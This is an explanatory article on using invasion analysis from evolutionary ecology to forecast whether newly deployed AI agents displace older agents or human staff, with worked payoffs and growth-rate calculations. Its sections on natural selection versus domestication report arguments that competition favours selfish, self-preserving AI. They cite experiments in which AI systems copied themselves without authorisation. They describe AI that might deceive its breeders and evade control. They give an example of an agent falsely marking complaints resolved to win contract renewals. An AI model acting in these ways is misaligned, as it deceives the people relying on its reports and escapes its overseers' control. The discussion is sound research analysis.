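# Invasion analysis for predicting whether newly deployed AI agent types displace existing ones

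## What invasion analysis asks and where it came from

Invasion analysis is a method from evolutionary ecology for predicting what happens when a new type enters an existing population. The analyst first works out whether the new type increases while it is still rare, and then whether the older types disappear or persist alongside it. Biologists developed the method to study mutations and competing species. Researchers have recently applied it to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal on someone's behalf with little step-by-step supervision.

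Suppose a company releases a new customer-service agent into a market where most retailers with telephone support use an older agent and the rest employ human staff. After a month the new agent answers one call in a hundred. Its maker wants to know whether that share will rise. The older agent's maker and the human staff care more about whether they will still have this work in three years. They could not tell from a rise in the new agent's share, because the new agent might win contracts only from the older one, replace only staff, or mostly sign up retailers that had no telephone support before.

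Something like the last case may have happened in consumer apps. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) described a study of worldwide app usage from May 2023 to December 2025, in which every major language model release enlarged the whole market, with little evidence that one model took usage from another. ChatGPT held roughly 79% of that market and Google's Gemini about 12%. The finding may not apply to contracts or jobs, because a person can keep three apps on a phone more easily than a retailer can run three support desks.

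### Residents, invaders and growth when rare

An agent type is a group of agents that share a design or policy, which is copied whenever someone deploys more of them. The residents are the types already established in a population. Here they are the older agent and the human staff, whose way of working is passed on through hiring and training. The new agent is called the invader because its type starts out rare, not because it is hostile.

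The first question is easier to answer because the new agent starts out rare. While it answers one call in a hundred, it has almost no effect on prices, customers' habits or its rivals' behavior, so the analyst can treat the conditions set by the residents as fixed. The newcomer's invasion fitness is its long-run growth rate per copy under those conditions, while it is still rare. If this rate is positive, the type tends to spread, though it can still die out by chance while it has only a handful of copies. If the rate is negative, the type dies out. In an expanding market, a newcomer gains share only if it grows faster than the residents.

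A type that succeeds when rare may not keep succeeding as it spreads, because of frequency dependence, which means that how well a type does depends on how common each type is. Fraudsters have more reason to study an agent that answers sixty calls in a hundred than one that answers a single call, which favours the rare agent. Software firms write connectors for whichever agent most retailers use, which favours the common one. *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Diekmann, 2004) gives an everyday example of each kind. Driving favours the common type, since nobody gains by driving on the right in Britain or on the left in France, though neither side is better in itself. The sex ratio favours the rare type. When females outnumber males, each male has more offspring on average, so a mother who bears more sons gets more grandchildren.

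Invasion analysis requires copying, variation and competition for something scarce, but the population need not be alive. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find all three conditions in current AI: deployment copies models, training produces variants, and the variants compete for computing power, capital and attention. The systems don't need to intend to reproduce. Software differs from biology in how it passes on improvements. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), compares a population that adapts by selection alone with one whose members also inherit what their predecessors learned. Under selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best-suited type starts out rare enough. Inherited learning removes this dependence on initial rarity. In the customer-service market, the older agent's maker could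 therefore copy the newcomer's best features halfway through the invasion, changing the type under study while the analyst was still measuring it.

### Why a benchmark ranking does not answer the question

A benchmark scores each agent alone on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose a new agent resolves 86% of test queries and the older one 80%. That comparison is useful to a retailer, who must also weigh price, the cost of switching and the fit with existing systems. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage records from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, which sell access to language models. Open-source models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, yet their share of tokens, the units of text that models process, stayed below 30%. Measured intelligence and price therefore leave out much of what buyers want.

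Head-to-head ratings come closer, since they record how agents fare against one another. The best known is Elo, the chess system, which gives each player a single number. Balduzzi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), proved that such numbers can reproduce a set of win rates only if the results contain no cyclic component, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that near-copies of an agent in the pool can distort the ratings, which is a problem for software agents because their success consists of making more copies.

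Invasion analysis adds more to an ordinary ranking in some cases than in others. In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) introduced rare newcomers into uniform populations of game-playing agents and calculated how likely each newcomer was to take over. Among seven versions of the Go program AlphaGo there were no cycles, and the full version displaced all the others, so an ordinary ranking would have been enough. Ten agents that played simulated soccer formed many cycles. The third test used 56 snapshots of the chess program AlphaZero taken during training. The final snapshot ranked first, but one from 86.4% of the way through training ranked fifth, above later snapshots from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%.

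The paper that founded this line of work, Maynard Smith and Price's *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), contains an example of a misleading leaderboard. It simulates fights between animals that each follow one of five strategies. "Mouse" never fights dangerously and flees from anyone who does. "Hawk" fights dangerously until it is injured or its opponent retreats. "Bully" attacks but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting back. "Retaliator" fights by the conventions unless its opponent breaks them, and "Prober-Retaliator" does the same but occasionally tries an attack. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing a serious injury. A win earned 60 points and a serious injury lost 100, with smaller adjustments for scratches and time saved. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy in each row against the opponent in each column.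 The last column is calculated from those payoffs.

| | Mouse | Hawk | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator | Mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 22.8 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | 74.6 | −18.1 | −18.9 | 19.6 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 4.9 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 29.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 59.4 | 26.9 | 21.9 | 29.0 |

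A leaderboard based on row averages would rank Bully first and Retaliator third. To see which strategies can invade a population, one compares payoffs within the resident's column, because a rare newcomer meets almost only residents. Bully earns 41.5 in a population of Bullies, but Hawk, Retaliator and Prober-Retaliator all earn more there, so three of its four rivals can invade. No strategy earns more than the resident's 29.0 in a population of Retaliators, though Mouse equals it.

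### The four outcomes for two types

With two types, the analyst tests whether the newcomer can grow when the older type is resident, and whether the older type could grow back if it became rare. The two results can combine in four ways, and Maynard Smith and Price's payoffs contain an example of each.

| Newcomer grows when rare? | Older type grows back when rare? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
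| No | Yes | The invader fails | Mouse among Bullies earns 19.5 against their 41.5 |
| Yes | No | The invader displaces the resident | Bully among Mice earns 80.0 against their 29.0 |
| Yes | Yes | The two coexist | Hawk among Mice earns 80.0 against 29.0; Mouse among Hawks earns 19.5 against −19.5 |
| No | No | The result depends on critical mass | Retaliator among Hawks earns −22.3 against −19.5; Hawk among Retaliators earns −18.1 against 29.0 |

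With these payoffs, Hawks and Mice can coexist with Hawks at about 57% of the population, where both types do equally well. Above that share, Hawks meet each other too often and decline. At 57%, each type earns about 23.6, less than the 29.0 that Mice earned before any Hawk arrived, so a successful invasion can leave everyone worse off, including the invader.

Critical mass is the easiest outcome to misread from early sales. A lone Retaliator loses ground among Hawks, so an observer might conclude that the strategy can't spread. But Retaliators do well against each other, and they take over once they pass roughly 6% of the population (this figure and the 57% are calculated from the published payoffs). Similarly, a customer-service agent that works best when suppliers run the same agent could fail if retailers adopted it one at a time but succeed if a large chain adopted it all at once.

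### From animal fights to AI agents

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know why animals often hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle for mates without using their fangs. Maynard Smith and Price looked for a benefit to the individual, although biologists usually explained such restraint as a benefit to the species. They drew on earlier work on the sex ratio and on game theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had devised for human conflicts. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) recalled that applying game theory to animals had seemed unexpected at first.

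Their central idea was the evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can invade once everyone uses it. If an alternative does exactly as well as the resident, the resident must also do better against the alternative than the alternative does against itself. Otherwise, the alternative could spread by chance. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator evolutionarily stable, but by their own averages it doesn't meet this condition, because Mice and Retaliators earn 29.0 in every combination. Mice could therefore spread by chance, and Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once Mice exceed 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the main type because it can exploit them. So a harmless third type can determine which of two others prevails, and the number of human staff might likewise determine which of two agents prevails in the customer-service market. Stability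 also depends on the conditions of the contest. Hawk becomes the stable strategy if the chance of injury from a dangerous move is 90% instead of 10%.

Payoffs from staged contests are less suited to measuring success over whole lives, in which individuals age and move and conditions change from year to year. In *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?*, Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992) defined fitness more generally as the long-run growth rate of an initially rare type in the environment that the resident creates, averaged over all that variation. They also stated a two-way test, under which the newcomer replaces the resident, "except in very contrived cases", if it can invade and the resident cannot invade back. On this definition there is no general sense in which evolution maximises fitness, because each successful invasion changes the environment in which fitness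 is measured. A population cannot easily leave an evolutionarily stable strategy once it reaches one, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Metz and colleagues assumed that the outcome of one newcomer's arrival is mostly settled before the next newcomer arrives. Adaptive dynamics makes the same assumption. It grew out of this work during the 1990s as a set of techniques for following a trait through many small changes. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, Brännström, Johansson and von Festenberg (2013) list its two basic ideas, that the resident population has settled down when a new type appears and that the newcomer's eventual fate can be inferred from its early growth. Both ideas are doubtful in the market for language models, where Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leaders.

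Lo and Zhao trace the idea that software might evolve to a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin argued that self-reproducing artificial life could escape human control. They follow it to Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition among developers favours AI systems inclined to preserve themselves and gather resources. These were prose arguments, whereas *α-Rank* was an early calculation with real agents, all of which played games.

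Later studies used language models. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had two models write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then competed in small simulated populations. With ChatGPT-4o and the plainest prompt, an aggressive agent among cooperators earned 2.09 a round while the cooperators earned 3.00, and a cooperator among aggressors earned 1.55 while the aggressors earned 1.81. Neither type could invade the other, so this was a case of critical mass. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the protocol with four newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*. Those runs began with twelve players, at least two of each type. Because a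 type that makes up a sixth of the population is not rare, the payoffs are better evidence about invasion than the simulated winners are.

Two other studies used settings closer to a market. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who tend to copy whichever assistants earn more. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), twenty agents sold answers to arithmetic problems, and mutated copies of the most profitable agents replaced agents that went bankrupt. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward.

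### The order of work

Diekmann describes the biologist's procedure in four steps: choose a trait, test whether a rare mutant can invade, determine whether it replaces the resident or coexists with it, and look for types that no other type can displace. Applying this procedure to deployed agents requires some extra work at the beginning and in the middle.

The analyst first defines the population. For the customer-service agent, that means deciding which retailers count, whether the human staff form one type or several, and whether a "copy" is a contract, a running instance or an answered call. The analyst then calculates the newcomer's growth rate when rare, which is comparatively easy because the residents' environment stays fixed. Determining the outcome is harder because the newcomer changes that environment once it is common. Diekmann warns that no generally applicable tools exist for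 this stage, though the two-way test settles many cases. Next, the analyst checks whether the calculated growth rates match what retailers do, using simulated populations before release and usage records afterwards. Finally, the analyst considers long-run change, since each type that establishes itself becomes part of the environment that the next release enters.

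## Choosing the population, the agent types and the measure of growth

Invasion fitness is a growth rate per copy, so the analyst first decides what to count. The customer-service agent's maker could track running instances, contracts, answered calls, computing power, tokens or revenue. These quantities often rise and fall together, but when they don't, the same release can appear to invade by one measure and fail by another.

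The table shows an invented market of software agents only. In January every agent charges $1.00 a call. By July the newcomer has signed up many small shops and reasons longer about each call. It now charges $0.60, while its rivals charge $0.80.

| Measure | Newcomer in January | Newcomer in July | Newcomer's growth | Whole market's growth | Newcomer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers | 10 | 30 | ×3.0 | ×1.1 | 1.0% to 2.7% |
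| Calls a month | 10,000 | 15,000 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 | 1.0% to 1.0% |
| Tokens a month | 50 million | 300 million | ×6.0 | ×1.5 | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| Revenue a month | $10,000 | $9,000 | ×0.9 | ×1.2 | 1.0% to 0.8% |

A chip supplier would see the newcomer growing sixfold, while an investor would see it losing money in an expanding market. Measured by calls, it has only kept pace. Calls are the best measure for human staff who fear replacement, because each call an agent answers is one fewer for them. Tokens can't be used to compare agents with staff, because people don't consume them.

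In real data, which model leads also depends on how growth is measured. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. The most downloaded model was a filter that detects explicit images, but the model with the most "children", meaning versions other people had built from it, was the image generator FLUX.1-dev. People can use a filter constantly without wanting to modify it.

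### What limits growth

The right measure depends partly on what the types are competing for. If retailers receive a fixed number of calls, each call one agent gains is lost by another agent or a person, so the analyst should count calls. If computing power is scarce, an agent that needs half as much of it per call can answer twice as many, so the analyst should count calls per unit of computing power. For consumer apps the limit may be attention, so minutes of use would be more informative than downloads. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* the limit is money.

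The factor limiting a new agent's growth can change during an invasion. At first, its maker might have too few chips to serve every willing customer. A year later, the maker might have spare chips but no more customers to win. The ten largest model families in the Hugging Face data grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Extrapolating the growth rate from the steep part of such a curve would greatly overestimate later growth.

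### What makes two agents the same type

A deployed agent combines a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) with a system prompt (its standing instructions) and tools, such as access to a database of orders. Two retailers can run the same weights with such different prompts and tools that their customers would take the two agents for rival products.

Researchers define agent types differently. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, a type is a system prompt, and all twenty agents start with mutated copies of the same one. Willis and colleagues define a type by its language model and the attitude the user asks it to adopt, each of which changes at random with a probability of 0.25% per generation. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses whole trained models and their lineages as the unit.

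The best definition of an agent type depends on the question, but a sensible rule is to define it by whatever people copy as a whole, provided that differences in it affect how fast it spreads. The type is the prompt if retailers share successful prompts, or the product if they buy a finished one and never edit its prompt. A definition that is too broad can hide a displacement. When a company moves all its customers from version 1 of a model to version 2, a count by developer shows no change, but a count by model weights shows that one type has replaced another. The replacement may have happened only because the company retired version 1.

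In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's objection to treating whole AI systems as the things that evolve. Drexler argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that one "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then vanish. This is a good reason not to treat each running instance as an organism, but it matters less for a market forecast, because the retailer still renews or cancels a contract for the assembled product.

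### How types multiply and what they pass on

Copying is most faithful when the developer deploys more copies itself, since it can run the same weights, prompt and tools on more machines. It is a little less faithful when new users adopt the agent, because each retailer adds its own instructions and connects its own systems. The weights stay the same, so the model spreads more reliably than any particular behaviour.

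Perfect copying would stop a biological population from evolving, but it doesn't prevent invasion, which doesn't depend on new mutations. If two unchanging agents are already on sale, one can still displace the other. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes how perfect copying arose in experiments where language models reproduced themselves with heritable variation. When the weights served as the genome, mutations broke the models' ability to replicate. Some populations collapsed, and others switched mutation off, after which they copied themselves perfectly and no longer evolved.

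Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on new data, produces a model that is related to the original but not identical to it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines the resulting family tree. The root is a pretrained model, and every other model has exactly one parent, whose weights it starts training from. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) found that in two families of small image classifiers, similarity to the ancestor fell with every round of fine-tuning, though the relationship was still detectable after several rounds. Large models trained on varied data usually keep more of what they learned.

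The Hugging Face study is the broadest evidence on inheritance. Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and intended task, as a rough equivalent of DNA, and compared the wording of these records for pairs of fine-tuned models. Members of the same family resembled each other far more than random pairs did. But siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent. If children differed from their parents only through random changes, they would resemble their parent more than each other, so the siblings must have changed in similar ways.

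Across 320,065 cases of inheritance, the child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of cases and its intended task in 23%. Licences tended to change from restrictive to permissive, sometimes apparently against the parent's terms, and language support narrowed towards English. The child's documentation was about half as long as the parent's. These records describe what uploaders wrote about a model, and the people who fine-tune models choose the licences, so the records are weak evidence about whether behaviour passes from parent to child.

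Directed change of this kind can look like an invasion. Suppose that 1% of models have a permissive licence and that every model leaves the same number of children. If 15% of the children of restrictively licensed models switch to a permissive licence and none switch back, the permissive share rises to about 16% in one generation, even though permissive models have no growth advantage. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* controls for this with a set of runs that kept prompt mutation and inheritance but removed the incentives. Any trend in those runs came from the way prompts mutate, not from success in the market.

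The remaining channels copy less of an agent, or copy it more selectively. Distillation trains a new model on the answers of an older one. The new model can learn only what those answers reveal, so a trait that appears once in ten thousand calls, such as an unusual response to attempted fraud, may not carry over. Rivals may also copy a single feature without the rest of the agent, so the feature can take over a market while the agent that introduced it disappears. Biologists call this kind of copying horizontal transmission, because traits pass between contemporaries instead of from parent to child. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that it mixes lines of descent and weakens natural selection.

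AI systems can design their own successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result on programming benchmarks. A successor built this way inherits the traits that help it pass the tests, but other traits may change unnoticed. Lo and Zhao model agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. When the test rewards the wrong behaviour, generating more variants only leads the agents to that behaviour sooner, even as their scores improve.

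### Natural selection or domestication

Whether this counts as natural selection depends on how broadly one defines the term. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: individuals vary, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development meets all three.

Hendrycks then argued that selection would favour selfish AI, meaning AI that spreads at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told only not to get caught, so competing companies have a reason to loosen the constraints. Animals cooperate mostly with relatives or with partners who can return the favour. Hendrycks thought neither condition would hold between people and much more capable AI systems.

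Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Whether selfishness evolves depends on who controls reproduction. So far, people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, and they can foresee some of the effects of a change. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, but they don't mean that it is safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI that copied itself without supervision and competed for resources would be dangerous.

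One objection is that a capable AI system might work out which traits people are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would have to be selfish already to do this, so the pretence can't explain where selfishness came from. That is a fair reply about origins, but it doesn't settle whether such a system would spread if it arose for some other reason, which is the question invasion analysis is meant to answer. Boudry later argued that whether a deployed language model deceives anyone has no effect on its future spread. This seems too strong for commercial agents. If a retailer uses an agent's own records to decide whether to renew its contract, an agent that marks unresolved complaints as resolved will win more renewals.

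The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in the journal PNAS in April 2026. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They think breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that farmers selected for traits that had no effect on their ability to control the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people and escape control. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction also favours the variants best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant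 bacteria.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are a weak comparison, because nobody gives them access to email, money or other computers. Boudry gave a stronger answer to another objection, from Müller and colleagues. They had pointed out that when developers publish a model's weights, thousands of people can copy and modify it, which resembles an ecosystem more than a farm. Boudry responded that these people are still breeders, however many there are. Farmers and dog owners with different aims produced many varieties of crops and dogs, and such variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

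In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They accept that this ability didn't evolve, but think it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry countered that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding the genetics.

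Most commercial agents still fit the domestication account, since someone decides to buy and deploy each one, but the boundary isn't fixed. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties of a deployed system: whether it can create new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in later versions, whether it can modify those components, whether some versions do better than others, and what outside systems it can reach. An analyst can also use the answers to decide where to look for growth. If people do all the copying, the analyst studies buyers and developers. If the system can rent servers and start copies of itself, the analyst also studies its access to money and computing power.

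### When the agent is part of a larger unit

The biologist Paul Rainey considers a different unit, humans and AI combined. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argued that the two could come to form a single evolving individual if children inherited the AI systems their parents used. The biological precedent is the merger of two kinds of microbe into the complex cell. One microbe became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and is controlled by the other's genes.

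*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes today's language models as having "persistence without descent". Their makers retrain and update them, but the models don't reproduce independently. This description fits a central service that its maker keeps updating, which is one long-lived entity. It is compatible with the family trees on Hugging Face, because those trees track downloaded models, which have descendants that develop separately. An analyst could treat the service as persistent and still count the contracts through which it spreads.

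Rainey's most useful suggestion for market forecasts is that AI could let companies reproduce. Businesses vary and compete, but they rarely produce offspring that resemble them. That could change if a business encoded its routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge in a portable AI system, which could then be set up elsewhere and recruit new staff. Competition would then act on the combination of business and AI. If a retailer opened twenty branches this way, each with the same agent and the same procedures for its human staff, the analyst should count branches, because neither the agent nor the staff spread separately.

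### What the method requires

A forecaster can use invasion analysis without settling whether AI undergoes natural selection or domestication, because a breeder's preferences are part of the environment in which a newcomer grows, just as a predator's are. The types must last long enough for the forecaster to measure their growth. If every retailer rewrites its prompt each week, prompts change too quickly to serve as types, and the forecaster should track the underlying models instead. The types must also grow at different rates, since otherwise their shares change only through chance or conversion from one type to another.

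The agents don't need to intend to spread, and they don't need to be able to copy themselves either. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, the simulation did all the copying, and the agents still evolved.

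## Calculating whether a rare newcomer grows

The invasion fitness of a rare type y, where type x is resident and has settled, is written s(y, x). Metz and colleagues calculate it by taking the logarithm of the newcomer's numbers after a long time, subtracting the logarithm of its starting numbers, and dividing by the time elapsed, keeping the resident's conditions fixed. If time is in months, a value of 0.10 means growth of about 10% a month.

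A resident's fitness in its own environment, s(x, x), is zero, because a few extra copies of the resident grow at the same rate as all the others, and a settled population doesn't grow. An analyst can check a forecast by putting the resident's figures into the model. If the answer isn't zero, the model describes the wrong environment. In an expanding market, the analyst first subtracts the resident's growth, so an agent that grows 2% a month while the resident grows 3% has a fitness of −0.01.

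### The resident's environment comes first

Diekmann shows why with a chemostat, a laboratory vessel in which microbes live on one scarce nutrient while a steady flow washes some of them out. The resident microbes eat the nutrient down until their growth just replaces what the flow removes, and a newcomer has to live on what is left.

Suppose the flow removes microbes at a rate of 0.20 an hour, and each microbe in a fresh vessel takes up 1.0 unit of nutrient an hour. The resident turns half of what it eats into new microbes, so it multiplies until uptake per microbe falls to 0.4 units an hour, where growth equals removal (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20). A newcomer that converts 45% would grow at 0.45 × 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.25 an hour in the fresh vessel. In the resident's vessel its rate is 0.45 × 0.4 − 0.20 = −0.02, so it dies out. A pilot with retailers that have never used a customer-service agent resembles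 the fresh vessel. The same agent may shrink in a market where an older agent already holds the contracts that are easiest to win.

When a single resource limits all types, the calculation is simpler. A newcomer can invade if it can maintain its numbers at a lower level of that resource than the resident needs. If agents competed only on price, for example, the analyst could compare the lowest price at which each could stay in business.

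Types often compete less strongly with each other than with their own kind. Bovier and Kraut (2026), in *Stochastic individual-based models*, include this in their formula:

s(y, x) = b(y) − d(y) − c(y, x) · n(x)

Here b and d are the newcomer's birth and death rates without competition, n(x) is the settled number of residents, and c(y, x) is how much each resident reduces a newcomer's growth rate. Suppose the older agent would grow at 0.50 a month in an empty market. Once its numbers settle, competition among its own copies cancels that growth. A newcomer would grow at only 0.45 in an empty market, but it appeals to somewhat different retailers, so it faces only 80% of that competition, or 0.40. Its fitness is 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, so it can invade even though it would grow more slowly than the older agent in an empty market. If there are several residents, such as the older agent and human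 staff, the analyst subtracts the competition from each.

In some cases, none of this matters. Meszéna, Kisdi and colleagues (2001), in *Evolutionary Optimisation Models and Matrix Games*, describe models in which each type has a fixed score W whatever the others do. Fitness is then W(y) − W(x), so ranking the scores gives the right answer.

### Growth, the reproduction number and early extinction

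Suppose each user of a new agent in the resident's market brings in an average of 0.30 new users a month, and users leave at a rate of 0.20 a month. Invasion fitness is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 per month, so the number of users doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.10, or about 6.9 months.

The reproduction number is the average number of new users that one user brings in before leaving. Users stay for 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 months on average, so the number is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5. It exceeds one exactly when fitness is positive, but it doesn't measure how fast the agent spreads. An agent that gains 0.06 users per user a month and loses 0.03 has a higher reproduction number, 2.0, yet takes 23 months to double. *Fitness* (Metz, 2006) finds that evolution maximises the growth rate or the reproduction number only under very special conditions.

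Positive fitness doesn't guarantee survival, because the first user may leave before recruiting anyone. The chance of this kind of bad luck follows from a birth-death process, a model in which each user independently recruits or leaves at constant rates. Let q be the chance that a newcomer starting from one user eventually dies out. The first event is a departure with probability 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.4, which ends the matter. With probability 0.6 it is a recruitment. There are then two users, and the newcomer dies out only if both of their lines do, which has probability q × q. Therefore:

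q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The chance that the newcomer has died out by a given date starts at zero and rises with time, so it levels off at the smaller solution. The newcomer therefore dies out with probability 2/3 and escapes with probability 1/3. In general, the chance of escape is (b − d) ÷ b when b exceeds d, and zero otherwise.

A new agent is much less likely to die out early if it launches with more users. With five independent first users, the chance that it survives is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, and with ten it is 98%. Turnover matters too, as Bovier and Kraut point out. An agent that gains 0.60 and loses 0.50 also has a fitness of 0.10, but if it starts with one user, its chance of surviving is only one in six.

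Early luck also distorts estimates of growth. If many agents with the original rates each started from one user, about 42% would still have users after a year. Those survivors would average 8 users, compared with 3.3 across all launches. An analyst who looked only at the survivors would estimate growth of 0.17 a month instead of 0.10.

Fritsch, Campillo and Ovaskainen (2018), in *A numerical approach to determine mutant invasion fitness and evolutionary singular strategies*, studied the same problem in bacteria that must reach a certain size before dividing. A mutant's chance of survival depends on the mass of the first mutant cell, much as a new agent's chances depend on whether its first customer is a stable chain or a shop about to close. A tiny survival probability is hard to distinguish from zero numerically, so Fritsch and colleagues calculate the growth rate instead, which is positive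 exactly when survival is possible.

### Payoffs from repeated encounters

Some agents succeed or fail mainly through their dealings with other agents, as bargaining agents do. Let E(y, x) be what type y earns on average against type x. Comparing payoffs within the resident's column, as before, gives the payoff rule:

s(y, x) = E(y, x) − E(x, x)

For ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategy among cooperators, for example, the rule gives 2.09 − 3.00 = −0.91.

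If the two payoffs are equal, the occasional meetings between newcomers decide the outcome. When newcomers make up a small share ε of the population, their lead over the residents is:

(1 − ε) × [E(y, x) − E(x, x)] + ε × [E(y, y) − E(x, y)]

In a tie the first bracket is zero, so the second determines the sign. This gives Maynard Smith and Price's condition for ties, that E(x, y) must be greater than E(y, y). Suppose every deal with a resident earns each side 5 points, but two newcomers recognise each other, skip a credit check and earn 6 each. A lone newcomer has no advantage. When newcomers are 2% of the population, they earn 0.02 points more per deal on average than residents, and the gap grows as they spread.

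Payoffs are measured in points or dollars, so the analyst also needs to know how strongly people respond to them. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, each user compares their payoff with that of another user chosen at random, and is more likely to copy the other's set-up the better it has done. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which measures payoffs from language models playing a group game, uses the same kind of rule. With its settings, a user has a 73% chance of copying someone who earns one point more and a 27% chance of copying someone who earns one point less. If everyone makes one comparison a month, a rare newcomer with a one-point lead gains 0.73 users a month for each one it has and loses 0.27, so its fitness is 0.46. If users were half as sensitive to payoffs, its fitness would fall to 0.24 but stay positive.

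The payoff rule fails in very small populations. The smallest population in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is six agents at one table. A single newcomer plays with five residents, while each resident plays with four residents and the newcomer. The residents' payoff is therefore no longer E(x, x), and the newcomer could earn more than the residents merely by harming them. The analyst then has to calculate both types' payoffs for each possible mix.

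### Several groups of users

Suppose retailers and delivery companies can both use the new agent. Retailers that adopt it ask their delivery companies to do the same, so that the two agents can trace missing parcels together. Delivery companies also recommend it to retailers. The table shows the average number of users that one existing user adds or removes each month.

| | Per retailer | Per delivery company |
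|---|---|---|
| Change in retailers | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Change in delivery companies | +0.15 | −0.05 |

Use of the agent would shrink by 10% a month among retailers alone and by 5% among delivery companies alone, so a trial limited to either group would end in rejection. But each month, 100 retailers using the agent lose 10 of their group and bring in 15 delivery companies, a net gain of 5 users. Every 100 delivery companies using it lose 5 and bring in 5 retailers, which leaves the total unchanged.

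The overall growth rate λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table, meaning the rate at which both groups can grow together in constant proportion. It solves:

(−0.10 − λ)(−0.05 − λ) − 0.05 × 0.15 = 0

The larger solution is about 0.015, so the agent grows by 1.5% a month and doubles in a little under four years. Users settle at about 30% retailers and 70% delivery companies. This matches the net gains above, since 30% of users add 0.05 each and the rest add nothing on balance. A newcomer that shrinks in each of two groups alone still grows overall if the product of the two recruitment rates (0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075) exceeds the product of the two rates of decline (0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005).

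Growth in the first months depends on who adopts first. It starts at 5% a month if the launch is among retailers alone and at zero if it is among delivery companies alone, but approaches 1.5% a month in both cases. Bovier and Kraut prove a similar result for organisms that switch between several forms. A mutant can invade only if the largest eigenvalue is positive, and if it survives, its forms settle into fixed proportions.

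### Good and bad periods

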